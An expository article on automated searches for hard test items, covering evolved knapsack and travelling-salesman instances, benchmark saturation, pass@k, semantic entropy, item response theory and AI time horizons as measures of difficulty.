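# Automated search for hard test items and what it shows about AI capability

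## How a search for hard test items works

In an automated search for hard test items, a program generates many candidate problems, gives them to an algorithm or an AI model, keeps those that the algorithm or model handles worst, and builds new candidates from them. The method is older than language models. In *Travelling salesman problem instances evolved against Lin-Kernighan variants*, van Hemert (2005) bred sets of cities for the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through all the cities, and kept the sets on which a standard solver took longest. Researchers now use the same method to produce questions, programming tasks and images for AI models.

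A single concrete problem is called an *instance* in optimisation and an *item* in tests of AI models. The *target* is the algorithm or model whose failures guide the search. The search's designer first chooses how the program will represent an item, such as a list of coordinates, a paragraph or a piece of code, because the program can only alter what it can store. The program then generates candidates, often by changing an existing item, called a *seed item*. A *validity check* removes candidates that are ill posed, paired with a wrong answer or too unrealistic to keep. The target attempts the rest, and a *difficulty measure* turns each attempt into a number, such as solving time, distance from the best answer or rate of failure. The program uses the hardest candidates to generate the next round. Most difficulty measures also need an *answer source*, which supplies the correct answer to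 each new item.

### A small case: packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, a bag can hold a total weight of W, and each object has a weight and a value. The task is to pack the most valuable load that fits. Suppose the target is a greedy rule that packs objects in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, for as long as they fit.

The University of Cambridge's *Example Class* (2019), an exercise sheet with solutions, contains an instance on which this rule does badly. It has a small object with value 2 and weight 1, and a large object with value W and weight W. The greedy rule packs the small object first because it offers 2 per unit of weight and the large one offers only 1. The remaining capacity is W − 1, which is too little for the large object. Greedy therefore gets a value of 2, while the optimum is to pack the large object alone for a value of W, which is W/2 times as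 much.

A search finds this quickly. It represents each instance by a single number, W, starts from a seed with W = 4, and tries half and double the current value in each round. The validity check requires weights and values to be positive whole numbers and each object to fit in the bag on its own. The difficulty measure is the optimal value divided by the value the greedy method gets. The seed scores 2. Halving W gives an instance that scores 1 and doubling it gives one that scores 4, so the search keeps W = 8. Ten doublings from the seed bring W to 4,096 and the ratio to 2,048, and the search can keep going.

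The answer source here is exact dynamic programming, which fills in a table of the best value attainable from the first j objects at each capacity c. For each new object, it takes the larger of two values: the best load without the object, or the object's value plus the best load for the remaining room. The last entry for our instance is the larger of 2 and W + 0, which is W. This instance is easy for a computer to solve exactly, because at W = 4,096 the table has only about 8,000 entries, and two objects allow only four possible loads. The search has therefore exposed a flaw in the greedy rule but has not found a hard problem, even though the knapsack problem is hard in general. The exercise sheet also gives a repair, which is to take the better of the greedy load and the single most valuable object. The repaired rule always achieves at least half the optimum, so no search against it could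 push the ratio past 2. On this instance, it achieves the full optimum.

The example also shows how much the results depend on the answer source. If the program had used the relaxed version of the problem, which allows fractions of objects to be packed, the optimum would have been W + 1. No real load reaches that value, so greedy would have looked slightly worse than it is. A search that rewards large gaps finds errors of this kind along with true failures.

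### The same loop with language models

*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) rewrites existing questions about company accounts, biomedical abstracts and contracts. Before the search begins, a model lists eight to eleven ways to make such inputs harder. In each of four generations, a "mutation model" writes eleven variants of the current item, each using one of those ways. A variant survives only if it still contains the evidence for the original answer, would be plausible in the profession and still runs under the benchmark's rules. Three separate model calls vote on each of the first two conditions. The target answers every surviving variant ten times, and its average score measures the variant's difficulty. The lowest-scoring variant becomes the current item for the next generation. If four generations produce nothing harder than the original question, that question is left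 unchanged.

This loop lowered the target's accuracy on 52.4% of the seed items, compared with about 13% when the same mutation model rewrote each item once under the same checks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the loop had up to 44 tries at each item and the single rewrite had one. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, held the number of tries equal. They searched for questions about a meeting transcript that assistants answer badly, with 200 questions per run. When a planning model chose the next kind of question from the results so far, 7.1% of questions exposed a faulty answer. When the kind of question was chosen at random, 2.9% did, and when all 200 questions were written at once, 4.5% did. The planned and random searches did equally well in the first round, but by the fifteenth the planned search had found 3.5 times as many failures. Feedback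 from the target does seem to explain the planned search's advantage, at least on the five transcripts in this comparison.

A search that creates new items also needs a correct answer for each one. Kumaran and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the input and keeping the answer fixed. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) let the question-writing model read a Wikipedia article that the target cannot see or, for mathematics questions, have it write Python code whose output serves as the answer. This help allows a model to write questions that it could not answer unaided. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reverses the usual order for programming tasks by having a model first alter a working solution, then derive the problem statement and the tests from the altered program.

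None of these arrangements is safe from error, and a formula in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *ProbeLLM*, helps to show why. Write f(x) for the target's output on item x, y\*(x) for the reference answer, and V for a verifier that returns 1 when it accepts the output and 0 when it does not. A failure is any x for which

V(f(x), y\*(x)) = 0.

The equation holds when the target is wrong, but also when the reference answer is wrong, when the verifier errs, or when x is so ambiguous that several answers are defensible. A program that only maximises failures does not favour the first case over the others. In a finance example from Kumaran and colleagues, changing the fiscal period that a question refers to may lower the model's score because the stored answer is no longer correct.

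Their search therefore also discards any variant on which the target scores zero in all ten attempts, because the task may have collapsed. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes sound items that the target can never solve. It is harder to tell how well the other checks work. When Kumaran and colleagues asked people to judge 40 rewritten items, majorities accepted 39 of them, including 19 of the 20 that the automatic correctness check had rejected. Either the check is too strict or the people were too lenient. On a separate set of 21 pairs with agreed labels, the check was right 85.7% of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Khairy and colleagues report a similar level of error for the model that grades their meeting assistants. On held-out answers, 15% of those it flagged as failures were acceptable according to the reference ratings.

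### Averages, worst cases and saturated benchmarks

The usual alternative to searching for hard items is to run a model on a fixed benchmark and report its average score. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, object that researchers often reuse test suites from earlier papers without checking how diverse the instances are, and that the average then hides the kinds of instance on which an algorithm does badly. Language models have the same problem. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 models performed across the subject areas within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then thinned out near-duplicate questions, most heavily in the benchmarks where performance was uneven. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, barely changed, but scores on the biomedical benchmark PubMedQA shifted, often by a statistically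 significant amount. The average score on an uneven benchmark therefore depends partly on how many questions of each type its makers happened to include.

Theoretical computer science has long used the opposite summary, worst-case analysis, which judges an algorithm by its poorest performance on any input of a given size. Roughgarden (2020) describes its strengths and weaknesses in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. A good worst-case guarantee holds in every application, so users need not know which inputs they will meet. But worst-case analysis can be far too pessimistic. The simplex method, a procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs, yet it routinely solves real problems with millions of variables. Worst-case analysis implicitly assumes that an adversary picks the input after seeing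 the algorithm, an assumption Roughgarden calls "Murphy's Law".

A search for hard items is a practical version of that adversary, but it examines only a finite number of candidates. The worst item it finds shows that the target does at least this badly somewhere. Worse items may exist, and a search that finds no hard items doesn't guarantee that there are none. As with the simplex method, the worst inputs may also be ones that no user would ever supply, unless the search includes a check for realism.

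The second motive for searching is *saturation*, the state of a benchmark on which leading models score too high to be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. Suppose the two models score 92% and 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The calculation uses an item count of only 100, the square root of the true number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.49, and the index is 0.78, in the "high" band.

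Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 reached 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the square root. If all 10,000 items were counted at full weight, the index in the example above would be practically zero, and only 18.3% of the real benchmarks would stay in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changes much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

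Developers have stopped reporting scores on some of these tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models exceed 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on it. *BenchEvolver* evolves new tasks from a programming benchmark that frontier models have nearly saturated, because writing replacements by hand is slow and expensive. Akhtar and colleagues, however, regard saturation as progress if the benchmark was sound and models have truly mastered what it covers.

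### Counterexamples, test sets and maps

Similar searches can aim at different products, which need different evidence. The least ambitious product is a single counterexample. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle about placing fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car can complete the circuit with the smallest possible tank. An earlier researcher had conjectured that a certain rounding algorithm never needs more than twice the optimal tank size. A search over lists of numbers found an instance where the algorithm needed 2.11 times the optimal size. A second search, in which a language model rewrote short programs that print instances, reached a ratio of 3.05. The researchers then simplified the winning program by hand into a family of instances with a ratio of 4.65. Any valid instance with a ratio above 2 refutes the conjecture,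 regardless of how it was found or how odd it looks.

A hard test set needs many items that separate models from one another. A set on which every model scores zero is as useless for comparing models as a saturated one. AutoBencher's search therefore rewards datasets that are difficult, spread models' scores apart, and produce a ranking different from the familiar one. Items that one model fails may not be hard for another. Khairy and colleagues kept 1,047 questions that at least one of three assistants had failed, but only 124 of them stumped all five models tested later.

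Mapping where failures lie takes more than finding one of them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for a single failure tend to settle on it, usually the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Huang and colleagues look instead for *failure modes*, recurring patterns with a common cause. They group similar failures, then pair those at the edge of each group with the nearest items that the model got right, to see where the failures stop. Smith-Miles and Muñoz make a comparable map for optimisation by placing instances on a plane according to their measured features. Both kinds of map depend on successes as much as on failures, so a search that saves only the failures discards data that the map needs.

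Even a good map does not show how often a model fails in use. Safety engineers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft treat estimating that rate as a separate task. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for situations that networks trained to predict physical scenes get wrong. It rechecks its selected cases with new random seeds but still warns that the collection does not estimate how common failure is in deployment.

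A model's failure rate during a search can differ widely from its failure rate on the saved questions, as the meeting assistants show. GPT-5.2-chat gave a faulty answer to 5.2% of the questions during the search against it. It failed 32.4% of the 1,047 questions that the searches against all three assistants had saved as failures. Neither figure measures how often it misleads people after ordinary meetings.

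## Ways of measuring how hard an item is

A search selects items that score high on its difficulty measure. Most measures are based on how one target model behaved on an item. Others use the behavior of many models, the structure of the item, or the time people need to solve it.

### Effort and solution quality

For a solver that eventually returns an answer, the simplest measure is effort, in seconds or in operations. If a randomised solver runs R times on instance x and takes sᵣ(x) steps in run r, its average effort is

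E(x) = (s₁(x) + … + s_R(x)) / R.

In *Phase transition properties of clustered travelling salesman problem instances* (2004), van Hemert and Urquhart counted steps because processor time varies with the hardware, the software and the programming. Their solver, Chained Lin-Kernighan, improves a tour by reversing segments of it, and these reversals account for more than 99% of its running time. They ran it 50 times on each instance because its random choices make a single count unreliable. Step counts from different solvers are not directly comparable, since their steps may take very different amounts of time. Measuring effort also leaves out the quality of the solution, so the two-object knapsack looks easy for greedy packing, which finishes almost at once but with a very poor load.

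The ratio to the optimum measures quality instead. In a minimisation problem, where the target's answer costs A(x) and the best possible answer costs OPT(x), the ratio is

ρ(x) = A(x) / OPT(x).

For maximisation the fraction is inverted, as in the knapsack example, so a perfect answer scores 1 either way. Calculating the ratio requires the optimum, and exact solvers can become very slow on large instances. A bound can replace the optimum, but a loose one inflates the score, as in the relaxed knapsack. The ratio also favours instances with a tiny optimum. An answer of 3 where 1 was possible scores 3, while an answer of 1,100 where 1,000 was possible scores only 1.1, though it misses the optimum by fifty times as much.

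Comparing the target with a rival solver removes the need for an optimum. If the rival's answer costs B(x), the gap is

G(x) = (A(x) − B(x)) / B(x).

If the target solver finds a 120 km tour and the rival finds a 100 km tour, the gap G is 0.2. If both find a 120 km tour when a 60 km tour exists, G is zero, and the search misses an instance that both solve badly. Maximising G makes sense for choosing between two solvers, but some of the instances it finds will suit the rival unusually well rather than being especially hard for the target.

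### Pass rates and scattered answers

For language models, the usual measure is the failure rate over repeated attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the pass rate is c/n and the failure rate is 1 − c/n. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard correction counts the ways of drawing k attempts from the n actual ones:

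pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the first formula gives 0.67 and the second 0.78. The choice of k matters to a search. A low pass@1 picks out items on which the target is unreliable, and a low pass@100 picks out items that it hardly ever solves.

The first formula holds for one item at a time and fails if p is an average over items. Suppose a model always solves one task and never solves another. Its average pass rate of 0.5 would imply a pass@5 of 0.97, but five attempts at each task would still solve only one of the two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed repeated runs of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. For 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, every run had the same outcome.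 A statistical model that predicted success from task length and treated runs as independent would have predicted about 60%. In a search, the pass rate will therefore often be 0 or 1, and won't show whether a small change has made an item slightly harder. When the pass rate is between 0 and 1, a handful of attempts gives only a noisy estimate of it.

A pass rate also requires a correct answer to compare with, while the spread of a model's answers does not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question and group those that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If group i holds nᵢ of the N answers, the version of semantic entropy that needs only the answers themselves is

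H = −Σ (nᵢ/N) ln(nᵢ/N).

In an example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), seven answers fall into two groups by meaning, one of four and one of three, and H is 0.68. H would be 0 if all seven answers had the same meaning and 1.95 if all seven had different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well this number predicts mistakes. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For entropy computed from the exact wording, the figure was 69%. Entropy may also rise with difficulty as people label it. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), the entropy that a trained probe predicted for a small Qwen model was higher for competition mathematics problems labeled as harder.

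If a model repeats the same misconception every time, its answers have zero entropy, so a search driven by entropy would discard the item as easy. Errors in grouping the answers can also distort the measure. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the method counted this as disagreement. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) uses a related measure, the entropy over candidate answers that a model finds similarly plausible, which also requires no correct answer. Maximising either measure is likely to produce vague questions with several defensible answers, unless a validity check removes them.

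### Item response theory

One way to depend less on a single target is to give the item to many models and count the share that fail. This is the approach of classical test theory, which, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes, makes few assumptions and suits large, mixed collections of results. But the share depends on how strong the models happen to be. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the two by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test takers together. In the two-parameter version, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a model of ability θ succeeds with probability

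P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For example, two items might both have b = 2, but the first has a = 1 and the second has a = 2. A model with ability θ = 1 has a chance of success of 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, on the first item and 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, on the second. For a stronger model with θ = 3, the chances are 0.73 and 0.88, so the second item separates the two models better. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same a.

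With enough models, b can be estimated very precisely. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the formula to the answers of 1,000 openly available models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500 and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. However, both groups came from the same pool, which contains many closely related models. Its 1,000 entries include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size. The agreement therefore shows that 500 models are enough to estimate b precisely for that pool, but not that a different pool would give the same values.

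Different values are to be expected mathematically, because the formula uses only the difference θ − b. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts have to fix the scale, usually by centring the pool's abilities on zero. If stronger models are added to the pool, every b falls although no item has changed. This shift is harmless because the items stay in the same order. But the order can also change if the new models have different strengths. For example, if the old models recall facts well and calculate badly, and the new ones do the reverse, an arithmetic question that used to rank above a factual one may now rank below it. For this reason, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) object in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that IRT estimates for AI quickly become outdated.

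The order of items by difficulty seems to hold under moderate changes. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated Rasch difficulties for the questions in six benchmarks, using results from more than 4,000 models for each. They then tested Qwen3 models from outside that pool, and accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the order of items by difficulty changes much less between language versions of a benchmark than their order by discrimination.

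A search that writes new items has a more practical problem, because a new item has no b until the pool has answered it, and its wording is a poor guide to b. When Paquin and Jain tried to predict b from a language encoder's representation of each MMLU question and its options, their predictions explained only about 13% of the variance. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes a more promising method, which shows a language model sets of easy and hard questions and asks it to explain the difference in words. Editing questions according to those explanations moved their difficulty in the intended direction.

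Maximising an item's estimated difficulty, b, without limit would be a mistake. If every model in the pool fails the item, the fit keeps improving as b rises, and only the analyst's prior assumptions limit the estimate. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy at the very top of the scale, where an item with a wrong reference answer would also appear.

### Difficulty read from the item itself

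Some problems have a measurable property that predicts how hard they are before anyone tries to solve them. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points match. With few links, almost any colouring works. With very many, a solver soon runs into a contradiction. Instances in between are the hardest on average. Researchers call this easy-hard-easy pattern a *phase transition*.

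Van Hemert and Urquhart found the pattern in the travelling salesman problem by varying the number of clusters the cities formed. They generated 50 maps for each number of clusters, with 50, 100, 150 or 200 cities. Effort peaked at one cluster for every nine or ten cities. They report that instances at the peak took about 5.9 times as many steps as randomly scattered cities. Beyond the peak, effort repeatedly rose until the cities divided evenly among the clusters, then dropped sharply when one more cluster was added.

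A program can aim for this ratio without running a solver on every candidate, so the search takes little compute. But the peak is an average, so a particular map at the peak may still be easy. The experiment also used only one solver, and the hardest ratio might be different for another. A search guided by the ratio alone would return only clustered maps.

Nobody knows of such a simple ratio for questions in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote 18 *rubrics*, scales with written descriptions of each level, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index for which 0.7 is usually considered good. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which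 it succeeds half the time, so it can be calculated without comparing the model to others.

In a preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show that adding hard items to a test can lower a model's accuracy without changing its estimated ability. Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% on a set of natural science items, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the hardest items in the set appeared 500 times over, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

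The levels also help to predict success on unfamiliar material. Zhou and colleagues tested a predictor that used the levels on whole benchmarks held out from its training. When they compared an item the model got right with one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 75% of the time. The rubrics cover only text, and the collection contains very few good items at level 5 or above, where a search for hard items would concentrate. A search that maximises the rated level may also produce items that the rater overrates, such as simple problems with intimidating wording.

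A third approach measures the information needed to find the answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, revives a 1998 test called the C-test, in which the test taker continues a sequence. One item begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, which are the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements. An item is easy if a short hint, here perhaps "chemical elements", lets a reference language model work out the continuation quickly. For visible terms t and continuation s, the difficulty is

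Kt(s | t) = the minimum over hints p of c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t).

The hints must lead the reference model from t to s. The first term, c(p | t), is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to hint p after seeing t, and τ(p | t) is the number of tokens it processes to reach the answer. A hint with probability 1/1,024 contributes 10 bits. If the model then processes 4,096 tokens, this adds log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, for a difficulty of 22. Each additional bit doubles the work that a systematic search through the hints might take.

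The generator starts from the rule, which determines the answer even when no model can find it. It still has to exclude sequences with two good continuations. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. With the small model Qwen3-14B as reference, 51 of 151 generated items passed every check. Difficulty and success had a strong rank correlation of −0.79 across twelve test takers.

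The formula may be more elaborate than these results require. The length of the hint in bits gave −0.78 on its own, and the improbability of the visible sequence without a hint gave −0.68. The scale also depends on the reference model. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, but at 283 bits with the weaker Qwen3-8B, which is well beyond the hardest item that could be certified with Qwen3-8B. Every value is an upper bound, because a shorter hint may exist. A search for the highest values would therefore produce some sequences with simple rules whose short description the program had missed, as well as sequences with intricate rules.

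### The time a skilled person needs

Human time has the advantage that anyone can understand it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, asks software engineers to complete tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Around four people typically attempt each task, though for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's value instead. An AI system's *time horizon* is the human time of the tasks that it completes with 50% probability. A version of the calculation that METR has tested, with one slope for all systems, assumes

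ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is the slope. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. It implies that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by replacing log₂ t with a curve that could bend but never fall. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in capability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

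The bent curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's scores. Much of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, and they find that human time predicts AI difficulty well across the full set of tasks. But they argue that equal ratios of human time do not always mean equal steps in difficulty. They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those now available. Human time may predict difficulty less well in other domains, and they cite earlier work that found little correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding.

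Measuring how long people take on an item is too slow to guide a search directly, because people would have to attempt every candidate. It is better suited to checking the finished items.

### When measures disagree

Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with simpler signs of difficulty. Questions that needed more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.49), but not in MATH, a set of competition problems (−0.08). Harder questions tended to have longer answers in MATH (0.56) but shorter ones in MMLU-Pro (−0.28), a tougher successor to MMLU. School grade and expert ratings corresponded only weakly to difficulty for models. A search that lengthened solutions might therefore produce harder items on one benchmark but not on another.

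Failure rate and a rubric for reasoning can rank the same two items in opposite orders. Suppose item A is a list of ten two-digit additions, all of which must be right, and item B is a single logic puzzle. The target gets each addition right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and solves the puzzle 60% of the time. It therefore completes item A only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time, so item A is harder by failure rate. The rubric ranks the puzzle as harder, because ten additions require no deeper reasoning than one. Zhou and colleagues call this bundling of tasks *amalgamation* and warn that it makes models look less capable than they are.

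A search that maximised the failure rate could keep adding sums, and with twenty, the target's chance of success would drop to 0.12. More sums would not raise the level of reasoning required, so a search that maximised that level would make the puzzle deeper instead, even if the target kept solving it.

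## Evolving hard instances for optimisation algorithms

Optimisation problems suit automated search well. Almost any list of coordinates or weights is a valid instance, a program can score the target algorithm without human judgement, and an exact solver can find the best answer if the instance is small enough. Researchers have run such searches since at least 2003, mostly with *evolutionary algorithms*, which keep a population of candidates and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones.

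### Breeding maps for a travelling salesman solver

In van Hemert's 2005 experiment, described in *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution*, each instance is a map of 100 cities on a 400 by 400 grid. The experiment targeted two variants of Lin-Kernighan, which shortens a tour by exchanging *edges*, the direct links between consecutive cities. Chained Lin-Kernighan repeatedly disturbs the finished tour and improves it again. Lin-Kernighan with cluster compensation is meant for maps with clustered cities, which the original method had handled poorly. It first calculates, for each pair of cities, the smallest possible length of the longest hop on a route between them. This length is small within a cluster and large between clusters, and the solver uses it to skip unpromising exchanges.

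The search for maps that are hard for one of these solvers had six steps:

1. Scatter 100 cities at random on each of 30 maps.
2. Run the solver on every map and count its edge exchanges. This count is the map's *fitness*, the usual name for a difficulty measure in evolutionary search.
3. Draw two maps at random and make the one with the higher count a parent. Choose a second parent in the same way.
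4. Create a child that takes each of its cities from one parent or the other at random.
5. Move each of the child's cities to a random place with a small probability.
6. Make 29 children, add the hardest map of the current generation, and start again from step 2 with these 30 maps.

After 600 generations, van Hemert saved the hardest map. The probability of moving a city in generation g was

p(g) = 0.01 + 0.49 × 2^(−g/2).

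The mutation rate starts at one half, falls to about 0.025 by generation 10 and is practically 0.01 from generation 20 onwards, so for nearly the whole run a child differed from a mixture of its parents by about one city in 100.

Van Hemert repeated the search 190 times for each solver, which took 3,306,000 solver runs per experiment. The solver ran only once on each new map, so some maps can survive only because that run happened to be unusually long.

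The table gives the mean number of edge exchanges on each set of maps, with standard deviations in brackets. The random set consists of the 5,700 maps that the searches started from.

| Set of maps | Chained Lin-Kernighan | Lin-Kernighan with cluster compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 130,539 (34,452) | 19,660 (12,944) |
| Evolved against Chained Lin-Kernighan | 1,753,790 (251,239) | 207,822 (155,533) |
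| Evolved against cluster compensation | 268,544 (71,796) | 1,934,790 (799,544) |

Chained Lin-Kernighan needed about 13 times as much computation on the maps evolved to be hard for it as on random ones. The solver with cluster compensation needed 98 times as much. The tours hardly got worse, since the search selected maps only for the computation they required. Chained Lin-Kernighan found the best possible tour on 84.7% of its evolved maps, compared with 95.8% of the random ones. The other solver seldom found it on either set (4.7% and 6.3%), so its speed on random maps came with longer tours.

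Van Hemert then looked for what the hard maps had in common. The number of clusters on a map depends on how close two cities must be to count as neighbours, so he counted clusters at every cutoff distance from 10 to 80 and averaged the results. Maps evolved against Chained Lin-Kernighan had more clusters than random maps, and the difference was largest for counts of two to six. They also had more short and long distances between pairs of cities and fewer medium ones, which suggests clustering without relying on a clustering program. Maps evolved against the other solver had about as many clusters as random maps, but their cities were closer together.

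Clustering alone cannot explain the difficulty, even for the first set. Van Hemert compared that set with the 50 hardest clustered maps from his earlier work with Urquhart. Those maps had about ten clusters on average, near the number at which 100-city maps take the most effort on average, yet Chained Lin-Kernighan needed clearly more exchanges on the evolved maps with fewer clusters. Van Hemert suggests that the positions of the clusters, how the cities are divided among them and the stray cities outside them also matter.

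In the swap test, each solver ran on the maps evolved against the other. Chained Lin-Kernighan needed 2.1 times its random-map effort on the other solver's hard set, compared with 13 times on its own. The solver with cluster compensation needed 10.6 times its random-map effort on the other's set, compared with 98 times on its own. Most of the difficulty was therefore specific to the solver the maps were evolved against, but some of it transferred. It is hard to say how general the transferred part is, because both solvers are variants of one method and may share its weaknesses.

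### Instances that separate two solvers

The swap test compares two solvers after the search has finished. Later researchers built the comparison into the difficulty measure, so that the search looked for instances easy for one solver and hard for another. The practical aim was *algorithm selection*, predicting from an instance's features which solver will do best on it. To learn to make these predictions, a program needs examples of each solver doing best, on many kinds of instances.

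*Exploring the Feature Space of TSP Instances Using Quality Diversity* (Bossek and Neumann, 2022) traces how the method developed. Mersmann and colleagues first evolved small travelling salesman maps that were easy or hard for a single algorithm, measuring difficulty by the gap between its tour and a known optimum. Later searches minimised the ratio of two solvers' scores. The solvers included EAX, a genetic algorithm that recombines the edges of good tours, and LKH, a strong descendant of Lin-Kernighan. Each beats the other on some maps.

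Both solvers usually find the optimum, so the score is a penalised running time. A run that does not find the optimum within the time limit counts as ten times the limit. With a limit of 180 seconds, a solver that finishes two runs in 5 and 7 seconds and fails on a third scores (5 + 7 + 1,800)/3, or 604 seconds. Failures dominate this score, so the search mostly selects maps on which only one solver times out.

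These searches separated the solvers, but the evolved maps looked just like random ones, partly because the mutations only nudged some cities or moved them to random places. Bossek and colleagues later added more disruptive mutations, such as an "implosion" that pulls all cities within a random circle towards its centre. The resulting maps were much more varied. But implosions create clusters by themselves, so clusters on these maps are weak evidence that clustering makes a map hard. A fair control would be maps produced by the same mutations without selection for difficulty.

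### Keeping the best instance of every kind

Most evolutionary searches keep only one instance per run, but *quality diversity* methods keep a varied collection. Bossek and Neumann divide the possible combinations of two features into boxes, each of which can hold one map. The program picks a stored map at random, mutates it and measures the features of the result. It stores the new map in the matching box if that box is empty or if the new map separates the solvers at least as well as the old one.

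One of their two pairs of features was especially hard to cover. For the first feature in this pair, the program draws an arrow from each city to its five nearest neighbours and counts the groups of cities that can all reach one another along the arrows. The second feature is the median depth of a city in the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network that joins all the cities.

The main comparison used maps of 100 cities and two simple rules for building a tour one city at a time. Farthest insertion always adds the city farthest from the partial tour, and nearest insertion adds the closest. The other methods were two plain evolutionary algorithms and two that reward diversity. Each method ran 30 times with simple mutations only and 30 times with the disruptive ones as well, with a million candidate maps per run. To make the comparison fair, Bossek and Neumann saved the other methods'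 intermediate maps in the same kind of boxes.

Maps that favour nearest insertion are hard to find. In searches for them on the harder pair of features, with all mutations allowed, quality diversity filled 1,780 boxes on average. The better diversity-based alternative filled 1,140, and the better plain algorithm filled 329. The plain algorithms got stuck because they accept a new map only if it is no worse than its parent. Improvements were rare, so they kept mutating the same few maps.

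For maps that favour farthest insertion, one competing diversity-based method filled more boxes than quality diversity did, 2,336 against 1,924, but its maps separated the rules less sharply. Farthest insertion's tour was 0.70 times as long as the other rule's on that method's median map, and 0.61 times as long on quality diversity's. A plain algorithm that worked on only one map at a time usually found the most extreme single map.

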